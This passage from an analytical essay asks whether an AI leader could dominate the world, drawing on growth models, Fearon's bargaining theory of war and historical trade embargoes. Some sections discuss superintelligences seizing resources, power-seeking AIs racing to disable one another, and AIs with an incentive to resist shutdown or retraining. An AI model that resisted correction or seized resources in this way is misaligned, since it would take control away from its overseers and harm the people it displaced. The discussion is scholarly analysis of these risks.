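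Kokotajlo later added a note to the essay admitting that the original argument "made a big mistake". In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate along a slip road, one three seconds behind the other, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind when they reach the motorway. Likewise, the gap in size between the economies of 60 and 40 grew, but they stayed five years apart.

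If two projects share nothing, each advances only on its own ideas. But if the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public discoveries, those discoveries advance its rival equally. The leader's absolute lead still grows slightly, but the rival needs far less time to reach the leader's current level.

Suppose that from year four on, each of the three projects has a yearly output equal to an eighth of the innovations it can use. That is about nine a year at first, so output doesn't jump. The gap now grows by about 6% a year, because the leader keeps only half of its extra output to itself. But the total that each project can use grows by about 25% a year, because each can also use what the others publish. After about eleven years, the gap has doubled from 2 to 4, but the total has doubled four times, so the second project is only five days behind.

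Keeping a three-year lead while the world sped up tenfold would be almost as hard for such a project as extending a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* therefore withdraws the argument behind Kokotajlo's earlier estimate of at least 30%.

Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world, asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. In the example, the gap between first and second doubles from 2 innovations to 4, but it falls from about 3% of what the second project can use to about 0.3%. Such a gap would let the leader dominate only if a few ideas were enough on their own, as with a weapon that nobody else could defend against.

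Rivals could also combine. If the second and third projects shared their secrets, they would have 34 hoarded innovations after four years, compared with the leader's 20. Kokotajlo answered that research is harder to pool than trade because it depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition is effectively another project, which could itself come to dominate. That point is fair, and it makes a bloc of laboratories or states a more serious candidate for dominance than the leader it formed to resist.

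In his review, Kokotajlo thought that a single company could probably still pull ahead if it was doing 30% of the important research when AI progress began to speed up. The forces that erode a lead would then be weaker, and the company could strengthen its position by attracting talent, collecting data from its users and lobbying for rules that held its competitors back.

### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

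How much a leader can keep to itself depends on which parts of AI development AI can itself advance. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or, with the help of robots, builds more chips. The software loop is likely to come first because the work is entirely virtual and laboratories have all the data they need to automate it. Each later type of intelligence explosion adds another loop to those already running.

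| Type | Loops needed | Slowest step | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain in effective compute | Who would hold power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Training a new model (months) | About 50% | 10¹² | Perhaps one country or company |
| AI-technology | Software and chip design | Fitting new designs into factories and printing chips (many months) | About 75% | 10¹⁸ | The US and its allies in the chip industry |
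| Full-stack | Software, chip design and chip production | Building factories (years) | About 90% | 10²³ using energy on Earth | Many countries, including China and the Gulf states |

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better software, so halving the calculations a program needs doubles effective compute. Progress in a feedback loop accelerates if doubling the effort put in more than doubles the output. Each doubling then takes less time than the last, because more than twice as much effort is available for it.

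For software, Forethought's best estimate is that each doubling of research effort yields 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The odds are even because that range includes both values at which the feedback loop fades and values at which it accelerates. For chips, each doubling of research has yielded roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Factories are simpler, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots as long as the raw materials last. None of these odds account for regulation or war.

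Of the three kinds of explosion, a full-stack explosion is the most likely to accelerate and would spread power most widely. It would need mines, construction firms and power stations, which favours large states and blocs and gives the owners of those industries something to bargain with. A software explosion is the least certain of the three. It would favour whoever already owned the most chips and the best algorithms, and it might be over before others could respond.

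In one of Forethought's scenarios, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then progress slows before the industrial expansion begins. A company that led in software could lose its advantage during the years it took to build factories. In another, software improves at least a millionfold, which shortens every later delay, and the industrial expansion starts before rivals have had time to catch up.

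A more recent estimate suggests that the loops are still too weak. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models each loop as a chain of elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. The strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities. Suppose that making AI 1% better raises research output by 0.6%, and that 1% more research output makes AI 1.2% better. The loop's strength is then 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, so each round of improvement is smaller than the one before and the process dies out.

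Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate from existing data that feedback cannot yet sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. They also distinguish narrow from broad abilities. An AI might become much better at the benchmarks of AI research without becoming equally useful to the rest of the economy. A leader in that position would have a growing lead in software but only a small one in economic output.

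### RAND's two-bloc model

Sytsma's model brings imitation, learning and investment together. It follows the gaps between a leading bloc and a following one in technology (*x*), in the use of AI across the economy (*z*), in hardware (*h*) and in income per person (*y*). Every gap is a logarithm, so 0 means equality, 0.7 a twofold lead and 4.6 a hundredfold lead. Three equations give the speed at which the first three gaps change:

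d*x*/d*t* = φ + λ₁*x* + β × min(*z*, *h*)

d*z*/d*t* = ξ + ρ*x* + λ₂*z* − τ × max(*z* − *h*, 0)

d*h*/d*t* = ψ + μ*y* + λ₃*h*

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. After that, the gaps drive one another. The table explains the other symbols and gives the range from which Sytsma drew each value, as well as the values in two of his illustrative cases.

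| Symbol | Meaning | Range | "Stable gap" | "Development flywheel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | Effect of the technology gap on itself (negative if imitation wins) | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| λ₂ | The same for the use of AI | −0.36 to −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| λ₃ | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| β | How much using AI improves it | 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
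| τ | How strongly scarce hardware limits the use of AI | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The income gap follows from the others:

*y* = ακ + (1 − α)(*x* + *z*)

Here κ is the gap in ordinary capital per person and α, which Sytsma sets at 0.3, is capital's share of income. If investment responds quickly, κ and *y* both equal *x* + *z*. If it responds slowly, the income gap takes longer to appear. When hardware is scarce, the hardware gap *h* replaces *z* in the income equation, because a bloc's chips limit how much AI it can run.

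Suppose first that hardware is plentiful and λ₁ is negative, so that technology leaks faster than it improves itself. A technology gap of *x* pushes up the use of AI until the gap in use settles at ρ*x*/|λ₂|. Wider use then improves the leader's technology at a rate of β times that gap, while imitation reduces the technology gap at a rate of |λ₁|*x*. The lead therefore compounds if

βρ > λ₁λ₂

In the "stable gap" case, βρ (0.08) exceeds λ₁λ₂ (0.0225), so the gap would grow without limit if hardware were plentiful. The same holds for the development flywheel, by a wider margin (0.81 against 0.04).

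Now suppose that hardware is scarce. The leader can use more AI only if it buys more hardware, which it pays for from its extra income. The same reasoning, with μ and λ₃ in place of ρ and λ₂, gives a different condition:

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

For the stable gap, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.015, so the lead fades. For the flywheel, they are 0.09 and 0.02, so the lead compounds. Only a shortage of chips therefore sustains the stable gap. Even then, the gap closes so slowly, with a half-life of about 32 years when investment is quick, that it hardly changes in Sytsma's twenty-year simulation. If learning from use, β, were just over 0.3 instead of 0.2, the gap would grow.

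The two conditions also show that a lead can compound without an intelligence explosion. In the flywheel case, technology leaks at 20% a year and AI workers are no more productive than people, yet the lead still compounds because the leader learns so much from using AI. Nobody knows whether β could be 0.9. Sytsma says β and ρ have no empirical precedent, so he let each range from 0 to 1.

### What the simulations found

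Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly drawn values. In about 20% of runs, the two blocs converged. In about half, the leader's income per person was at least a hundred times the follower's within twenty years. A longer head start had little effect on whether the gap grew, but it made extreme gaps more common. With quick investment, hundredfold gaps appeared in 46% of runs after a three-month head start and in 62% after two years.

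Technology was self-reinforcing (λ₁ was positive) in 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Of the other 82 gaps, 80 came from reinvestment in hardware. Gaps with self-reinforcing technology took about ten years on average to become hundredfold, and the others took longer.

These figures depend heavily on the range for λ₁. λ₁ is drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of draws are positive. Given the other ranges, a positive λ₁ always makes a lead compound, so at most 37.5% of the runs could have converged.

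The results are more useful when split by the sign of λ₁. About 2,500 runs would have had a positive λ₁, and nearly four in five of these produced a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 with a negative λ₁, only about 5% did, and more than half converged. The model is therefore evidence that extreme dominance is rare if technology will always spread faster than it improves itself. Dominance is common in the model if one expects an intelligence explosion, but that expectation mostly assumes the result.

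The upper limit of 0.50 is also shaky. Sytsma started from an estimate that better software has recently had the same effect as doubling computing power every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He then assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for technology in general, and that a quarter of the extra speed would survive imitation. The extra speed is 3 × 1.4, and multiplying by a half and a quarter gives about 0.5.

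But this product is a constant speed at which the gap would widen, whereas the model multiplies λ₁ by the gap. The two agree only when *x* equals 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When the gap is larger, the model makes it widen faster than the estimate supports.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The stronger policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows the growth of its hardware. At medium strength, it prevented 68% of hundredfold gaps when technology was not self-reinforcing and 6% when it was. A milder policy of keeping the leader out of other countries' markets prevented 15% and less than 1%, respectively. Acting earlier helped, especially when technology was self-reinforcing.

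Again, the model's assumptions partly explain why denial works poorly against an intelligence explosion. Medium denial lowers λ₁ by 0.04, so it can make λ₁ negative only if λ₁ was already below 0.04. Denial works better against other gaps, but that result comes from only about 80 runs. It does suggest that a slow lead based on hardware and investment is much easier to stop than one based on software, which seems right for reasons that depend little on the exact numbers.

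The model's largest omission is trade. Apart from flows of capital, the blocs are separate economies, so the follower cannot buy the leader's AI services or sell it anything it needs. Buying those services would let the follower use better AI than it could make, which would narrow *z*. But it might also give the follower less reason to develop its own AI, and the leader could spend the revenue on hardware, so it is unclear whether trade would shrink the lead overall. The model also cannot be used to test Hanson's argument that an actor grows rich through the division of labour with others, because neither bloc depends on the other for anything.

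The model also leaves out alliances, military action and changes in its parameters over time. Sytsma notes that imitation may get stronger as the gap widens, since there is more to copy. A gap that the model predicts will grow without limit would then become very large but stay finite.

### The speed of copying

The models treat imitation differently. Forethought's growth equation omits it, Kokotajlo's example represents it as the share of innovations that are published, and Sytsma's model represents it as a negative λ₁. A lead compounds when feedback is faster than imitation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a similar model to study what happens if a government slows its own laboratories while a rival six months behind goes at full speed. The rival advances through its own research and through technology that spreads from the leader. The faster technology spreads, the sooner the rival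 catches up, so the leader has to keep advancing to stay ahead.

Past rates of copying are only a partial guide to future rates if AI speeds up invention and imitation by different amounts. Kokotajlo assumed that leaks and spying would hardly speed up, because people and institutions would stay much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still made its first bomb four years after the United States did.

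Automating research might stop nearly all leaks. Spies recruit people, and few people would know the secrets of a laboratory run by AI systems. If those systems were loyal, it might also be easier to keep copies of one system from revealing secrets than to keep thousands of employees from doing so. A leader with much better AI would probably also be better at keeping hackers out.

Followers would have AI too, however, and they can learn a lot from what a leader sells or announces. Copying starts with more clues than inventing does, so AI that made invention a hundred times as fast ought to speed up copying about as much, but only if the follower's AI were nearly as good as the leader's. Engineers without such AI might still need months to understand a new machine, which could be obsolete by the time they had built their own. They would need access to the best AI, and a country with several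 competing AI companies would struggle to stop them all from selling it, whereas a single project could keep its best model for itself.

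## Conflict models: when a leader would rather seize than trade

Growth models show how large a lead could become, but an actor with a large lead might still leave the others alone. Comparative advantage seems to give it a reason to trade with them instead, since it can profit even when its partner is much weaker. But the leader has reason to choose trade only if it is worth more than the alternatives, which include seizing what the partner owns.

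### What comparative advantage leaves out

Yudkowsky made this objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped found. He was answering people who think superintelligences (AIs far more capable than humanity) would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same share of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it.

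Some people reply that humanity could pay for its sunlight by trading. Yudkowsky accepts the theory of comparative advantage and illustrates it with two countries that make hot dogs and buns.

But in such examples, both countries are assumed to keep their land and workers. The stronger country could still get more out of the weaker one's land than the weaker one does. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but taking it may have been more profitable. Likewise, when cars replaced horses, some horses were slaughtered for glue because their work no longer covered the cost of their hay.

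This is right as a matter of logic, and it applies to states and companies as much as to machines. But it doesn't show that a leader would seize anything, because seizing has drawbacks too. Yudkowsky could ignore them because he was discussing superintelligences that people couldn't resist.

### Trading compared with seizing

Suppose a leader produces 100 units a year by itself and gains another 4 from trade with a weaker neighbour. If it owned the neighbour's land, mines and power stations, it could produce 10 units a year with them. The leader values a permanent income at 20 times the yearly amount, so the trade is worth 80 to it and the neighbour's property 200. A war would end the trade whoever won. Attacking is therefore worth 200 times the chance of winning, less the cost of fighting.

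| Leader's strength | Chance of winning | Cost of war to the leader | Value of attacking | Value of trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the neighbour | 50% | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Well ahead | 80% | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Far ahead | 95% | 50 | 140 | 80 |
| Overwhelming | 100% | 20 | 180 | 80 |

The gains from trade are the same in every row, yet the leader prefers trade in the first two and war in the last two. Trade matters most in the second row, where the leader would attack if it had no gains from trade to lose. Trade can therefore protect the neighbour from a moderately stronger leader, but not from one that would win quickly and with few losses.

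The kind of wealth the neighbour has also matters. If most of it were skills that a war would destroy or scatter, the conquered property might yield only 3 units a year. A certain victory at a cost of 20 would then be worth 40, half as much as trade. But if better technology let the leader get 30 units a year from the same property, attacking would be worth 200, even with a 50% chance of winning and a cost of 100. AI probably makes this second case more likely, because a leader whose machines can do any job has less use for other people's skills and more use for their land and energy.

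### Why bargains fail

Even in the bottom row, the two sides could do better than fight. If the neighbour paid a tribute of slightly more than 5 units a year and kept trading, peace would be worth more than 180 to the leader, and the neighbour would survive.

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that war is always wasteful in hindsight, since both sides would have been better off agreeing on the same result without fighting. In his example, two sides bargain over $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if one side would win with probability *p*, and war would cost it *a* and its opponent *b* as shares of the prize, both prefer peace whenever the first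 side's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

Such a bargain can still be terrible for the weaker side. A leader with a 95% chance of winning a fight that would cost it only $5 would refuse any offer below $90. The weaker side could keep at most $10, so the bargain would preserve peace but leave power hardly divided.

Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational states might miss a bargain that both prefer to war. One is private information. If each side is sure it would win, war seems worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. Each could tell the other how strong it is, but both gain by exaggerating, and a state that proves its strength may reveal its war plan. Before the war of 1904, for example, Japan could not show Russia how it intended to win without making victory less likely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's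 theory, predicts that AI will make this problem worse. Satellites can reveal a rival's data centres but not what its AI can do, especially if developers stop releasing their best models.

The other reason is a commitment problem, in which one side can't bind itself to keep the bargain. It is most serious when power is shifting fast. Suppose two states are dividing something that yields 1 unit a year, and both value each year's unit at 90% of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. If they fight now, each has an even chance of getting all of it, and the declining state would lose 2 in the fighting, so war is worth 3 to that state (50% of 10, less 2). From next year on, the rising state would win 70% of the time. War would then be worth only 1 to the declining state (30% of 10, less 2), and the rising state would have no reason to leave it more than that. Even if the rising state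 gives up the entire unit this year, peace is worth only 1.9 to the declining state (1 now plus 90% of 1), so the declining state does better to attack now.

A permanent split of 60% to 40% would be worth 6 to the rising state and 4 to the declining one, more than either expects from war. But both know that the rising state would break the agreement next year. If its chance of winning were going to rise only to 55%, peace would be worth up to 3.25 to the declining state, which would then accept it. Fearon's general condition for an attack is

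δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, *c* is the cost of war to the declining state, and δ is the value of next year's income relative to this year's. In the example, the left side is 0.13 and the right side 0.02.

The declining state in this example attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if nobody would ever attack it. Neither state wants conquest for its own sake or misjudges the other's strength. Fearon thought a similar fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, though he doubted it caused the war by itself.

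### Reasons to strike first

With AI, either side could be the declining one. If a lead compounds, the followers lose bargaining power every year and have a reason to attack early. If imitation closes the gap, the leader loses bargaining power and has a reason to attack while it is still ahead. So the spread of technology can keep a lead from compounding but also give the leader a motive for war.

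Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals trailing the leader should see any project to build it as a threat to their survival. They might attack the project's data centres and chip factories before it was finished, using hackers, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. A state could run such a project without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project or thought they could win the race themselves.

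Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should prefer mutual restraint if each can verify that the others comply. They borrow the premise of a decisive advantage from people who want the United States to race, to show that it also supports not racing. If AI spreads through economies gradually, as electricity did, states have much less reason to attack early.

A leader could try to prevent such an attack by promising restraint. But no outside penalty could make it keep the promise once it had a decisive strategic advantage, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* says a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not have one. The post suggests using AI to detect whether leaders are lying about their intentions, or building a superintelligence that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. Rivals would need a way to check either safeguard,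 and the leader might be able to remove it later.

Fearon mentions an older remedy, in which a rising state gives away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. A leader in AI might share chips or models for the same reason. Unlike a promise, sharing them would reduce its lead immediately.

A large advantage to whoever attacks first creates another commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Future dealings don't deter them, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. No peace agreement can hold if striking first, instead of second, raises a side's chance of winning by more than the combined damage war does to both sides, measured as a share of what is at stake. For example, if whoever attacks first wins 80% of the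 time and war does each side damage worth a fifth of the stakes, striking first raises the chance of winning by 60 percentage points, while the combined damage is only 40% of the stakes.

Fearon doubted that states had ever been in quite that position. In 1914, Europe's leaders had extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. The danger would be greater if an AI could disable all of a rival's defences in one surprise attack.

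### A race between attack and defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, have modelled such an attack in a draft paper about AIs that pursue their own goals and seek power. In their Lag-Attack-Defense model, the first AI to complete its development prepares an attack that would permanently disable the second, while the second AI prepares a defence. If development takes a time *T*, the leader can attack at time *T* + *A*, where *A* is the attack time. The follower starts later by a lag *L* and needs a further time *D* for its defence, so it is safe at time *L* + *T* + *D*. *T* appears on both sides and drops out. The leader therefore prevails if

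*A* < *L* + *D*

The follower can lose even if defending is quicker than attacking, because it also has to make up for its late start. But if AI sped up attacking, defending and catching up by the same factor, the same side would still win.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow for uncertainty by giving each time a mean and a standard deviation, which measures how far the actual time is likely to be from the mean. The first two rows of the table are their examples. The other two rows are the second example with one change each.

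| Case | Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the leader prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | Nearly 1 |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | 0.003 |
| The same, with a quicker attack | 15 ± 3 | 20 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | 0.32 |
| The same, with more uncertainty | 15 ± 10 | 30 ± 10 | 3 ± 1 | 0.20 |

None of these inputs has been measured. Cutting the attack time by a third makes the leader about a hundred times as likely to prevail, so the model can't be used to predict the outcome until someone measures the times. Even without data, it shows that shorter lags, slower attacks and quicker defences all help to keep power divided, but not how much they would help in practice.

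There is little evidence about whether attack or defence has the advantage, and it comes from computer security. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed, which favours attack when budgets are small. As both sides spend more, the defender may find nearly all the flaws, so the advantage could pass to defence.

The simplest version of the model has several other strong assumptions. There are only two AIs, they know which of them is ahead, and the leader always attacks. Both need the same time for each task. A completed defence stops every later attack. The two AIs interact only once and never bargain.

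Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax some of these assumptions. If the leader weighs the risks, it attacks only when its chance of success is high enough. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace with the follower at 60, and a failed attack at 50. It will attack if its chance of success is above 20%. If retaliation would reduce the value of a failed attack to 0, the chance must be above 60%. If trade also raises the value of peace to 80, the chance must be above 80%. Trade and the threat of retaliation therefore reinforce each other.

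In this model, AIs that are unsure which of them is ahead are also more inclined to defend. This does not conflict with Fearon's theory that hidden strength can cause war by preventing a bargain, because the AIs in the model never try to bargain.

The model fits a contest between AI projects better than one between states because it assumes that a single successful attack has permanent effects, as it might between computer systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves think that a conflict between AIs and humanity would be more like a conventional war, and a conflict between two blocs surely would be too.

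### Making trade the better option

Goldstein has also argued, with the legal scholar Peter Salib, that the law could make peaceful trade more attractive than conflict. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AIs of roughly human ability whose goals differ from ours. Under present law, a company may switch off or retrain any AI it owns, so such an AI has a reason to resist and people have a reason to stop it first. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace than if both attacked.

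The proposed remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because the winner of a fight would control the courts. But courts can enforce small deals, such as trading some computing time for a vaccine. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, each will have earned more than 5,000 after 1,667 deals, which is more than it could get by attacking.

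That total ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just mean that more deals were necessary, but this is true only if the discounting is mild. If each deal is worth a fraction *r* less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/*r*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *r* is less than 0.06%. With one deal a day, that allows discounting of about 20% a year, but with one deal a month it allows only 0.7% a year.

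Mutual attack also remains stable, since a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If trade is worth 5,001, a side should trade only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the other will too. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance that the other will trade is enough. Legal rights could therefore make peace possible, but peace would be secure only if trade were worth much more than attacking.

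The prize is a fixed number in this model, so the model doesn't show what happens as the AIs get stronger. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI able to overpower humanity without risk might not need anything from it, and that trade would fail if people used up the resource the AIs were shortest of. If computer chips were scarcest, AIs might pay people to do jobs that would otherwise take up computing time. But if energy were scarcest, the AIs would do better to seize the power stations and let people starve. Yudkowsky made the same point using sunlight as his example.

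Companies already have the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AIs, and competing AI companies can take one another to court. No court can force a powerful state to pay, so the proposal would do little to protect a weak state from a strong one. The value of future trade could still keep the strong state from seizing what the weak one has, but only under the conditions in the trade-or-seize example.

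### Coalitions and deterrence

Weaker parties can also protect themselves by joining forces. Suppose a leader has a military strength of 40, three followers have 20 each, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength in the fight. The leader would beat one follower two times in three, but would beat all three together only two times in five.

Having many rivals also makes a surprise attack harder, because the attacker has to beat all of them. An attacker with an independent 80% chance of beating each of five rivals would beat all five only about a third of the time. But if all five used the same software, a single flaw might let the attacker defeat them all.

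Coalitions also have a commitment problem, because each follower would rather let the others do the fighting, and a leader can offer good terms of trade to those that stay out. Trade with the leader may therefore make a coalition harder to hold together. Kokotajlo pointed out that even a successful coalition could become the next candidate for dominance.

A state with nuclear weapons can deter an attack without allies. As Katzke and Futerman note, the United States might win an all-out war with China but is unwilling to lose a major city in it. In the trade-or-seize example, the leader's own economy is worth 2,000. Even with overwhelming strength, the leader would do better to trade if its victim had more than a 5% chance of destroying that economy in return. A small arsenal can therefore protect a state that has little to offer in trade.

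To overcome this protection, AI would have to let the leader find, disable or intercept nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. The leader would also have to gain this ability suddenly, since rivals that saw the danger coming could build more weapons, develop their own AI or attack first. However, deterrence protects only against attack, so it wouldn't stop a leader from outgrowing everyone else peacefully.

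A single AI project, by contrast, has no army, and its own government can cut off its electricity, so it would have to defeat that government or win it over before it could seize much from anyone else. If a Western bloc outgrew the rest of the world, the United States would find it harder to dominate its partners because Britain and France have their own nuclear weapons.

### Whether trading partners fight less

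Most research suggests that trade makes conflict less likely. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider, who found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite Saumitra Jha's finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less conflict between the two groups today. In an experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis randomly chosen to have the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were then more likely to vote for peace.

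Counting studies is a crude method, and countries may trade more because they are already at peace. The Israeli experiment avoids that problem because it randomly assigned who could trade, but it measured votes and attitudes, and whether a war breaks out depends on many other things. Trade does not guarantee peace, as Britain and Germany traded heavily until they went to war in 1914.

These findings also come mostly from parties that could not have conquered each other easily, so they are evidence about the upper rows of the trade-or-seize table, where the gains from trade can change the leader's decision. The closest historical parallels to the bottom rows are colonial conquests. In North America, settlers took the land of many peoples who had traded furs with Europeans for generations.

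## Historical records: closed economies and leaked technology

A leading civilization that wanted to dominate the others would probably have to give up trade, keep its technology from spreading, or both. Governments have tried each many times, and economists have measured some of the results. Isolation cost a few per cent of income at first, too little to stop a determined ruler, but far more over generations. Secrets leaked from nearly everyone who tried to keep them. The leaks mostly helped rivals that already had the skills and capital to use them, and much of the world still fell far behind.

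### Japan's two centuries of isolation

In 1639 Japan's rulers, who feared Christian converts and their Portuguese supporters, closed the country to nearly all foreign trade. They let the Dutch send one ship a year to a tiny island in Nagasaki harbour, and a few Chinese junks came as well. By the mid-1840s, exports were worth about 1.2 cents per person. An American naval squadron arrived in 1853. Japan signed a treaty in 1858, opened its ports in 1859, and had almost completely free trade within another seven years.

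Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, used this sudden change to measure the cost of isolation. They asked how much extra income Japan would have needed in 1851–1853 to afford, without trade, what it could have had with trade. They took Japan's actual imports and exports from 1868 to 1875, scaled them down to allow for growth since the early 1850s, and valued both at Japan's prices before it opened to trade. The value of the imports minus the value of the exports is the most Japan could have gained from trade. The true gain was probably a little smaller, because silk and tea may have become more expensive to produce as farmers switched to them.

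By this measure, trade would have added about 0.22 gold ryo per person. Nobody knows Japan's national income in those years, so Bernhofen and Brown estimated it by working forwards from one prosperous region in 1840 and backwards from national figures for about 1880. Their estimates range from 2.4 to 4.1 ryo per person, which puts the gain between 5% and 9% of income. They settled on an upper limit of 8 to 9%.

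Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from woollen cloth and muskets, neither of which Japan could make well. It kept no sheep, and its weapons had hardly improved in two hundred years. The goods for which Japanese prices survive, including nearly all the exports and most of the imports, account for only about a sixth of the gain. The figure for woollens is uncertain, though, because it is based on what Dutch and Chinese traders charged for tiny shipments around 1830, when the cloth was rare.

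Japan almost certainly lost more by missing two centuries of new technology. When the ports opened, Japanese workers still spun cotton by hand, much as Europeans had a hundred years earlier, and made iron by methods like those of fifteenth-century Europe. Abroad, inventions had cut the real price of cotton cloth and yarn by three-quarters between the 1780s and 1840. Bernhofen and Brown deliberately left this loss out by choosing years before Japan imported much foreign machinery.

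Their growth figures give a rough idea of its size. They assume that income per head grew by about 0.4% a year in the last decades of isolation, while the rate later in the century was 1.5%. Within about eight years, the difference would add up to more than the whole 8 to 9% gain. Trade doesn't explain all of the faster growth, since Japan also reformed its government and schools.

Japan's experience supports Hanson's view that an isolated group misses most of the world's inventions. But Japan had only 2 or 3% of the world's people and was far from the technological frontier when it opened, so it is a poor guide to what would happen to a bloc that already had most of the good laboratories. How Japan's isolation ended may be more relevant to such a bloc. Japan's rulers tolerated the yearly loss for two centuries and opened the country only when foreigners arrived with weapons that Japan could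 not match.

### The American embargo of 1807 to 1809

The United States tried something similar for a much shorter time. Britain and France were at war, and both were seizing American ships. In December 1807, at President Jefferson's request, Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports, partly to protect them and partly to pressure Britain. Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, estimated the cost of the next fourteen months, when the country came as close to autarky as it ever has in peacetime.

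Yearly exports of American goods fell from $49 million to $9 million. Farmers who could no longer sell abroad flooded the home market, and the prices of cotton, flour, tobacco and rice fell by 27% on average. Imported goods became about 33% more expensive. At these prices, the imports of 1807 would have cost $113 million instead of $85 million, while the exports and shipping services that paid for them would have earned $66 million instead of $91 million. The estimate of the loss starts from the $47 million difference between $113 million and $66 million, but the actual loss was smaller because some trade continued and people adapted.

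| Part of the calculation | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Trade of 1807, valued at embargo prices | −46.9 |
| Tariffs on goods that still came in | +7.7 |
| Net transfers from abroad | +1.5 |
| Producers switching to goods that the country used to import | +2.3 |
| Consumers switching to cheaper goods | +2.3 |
| Total | −33.1 |

The total is 4.9% of national income at the time. Irwin had little evidence for the last two gains, but extreme assumptions about them only change the total to 4.2% or 5.5%. With an import share of about an eighth, the autarky formula gives 2.6% for an elasticity of 5 and 6.5% for an elasticity of 2, so Irwin's figure is about what one would expect when people have had little time to adjust.

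Congress soon turned against the embargo, which had not changed Britain's policy. The House of Representatives had approved it by 82 votes to 45, but in February 1809 only 33 members voted to keep it and 82 voted against. In New England, where merchants had lost the most, the number of members in favour fell from 19 to 1, and some people talked of leaving the Union.

A loss of about 5% made the American government give in within fourteen months, while a loss that may have been larger did not change the policy of Japan's rulers in two hundred years. The size of the loss seems to matter less than who suffers it and what they can do about it. American merchants could vote and had friends in Congress. In Japan, the ruler's own treasury resold the few imported Dutch goods at about twice what it had paid.

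An elected government that stopped its AI companies from selling abroad would face opponents much like the New England merchants. The small ruling group that Forethought imagines would rule the same economy without facing such opponents, which makes it the more worrying of the two.

### The price of making every chip at home

Advanced chips are probably the closest modern equivalent of Japan's muskets, because few countries can make them and they have no substitute. In 2021 Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated that the plants needed to give each major region a complete chip supply chain would cost at least $1 trillion, and that chips would then be 35% to 65% more expensive.

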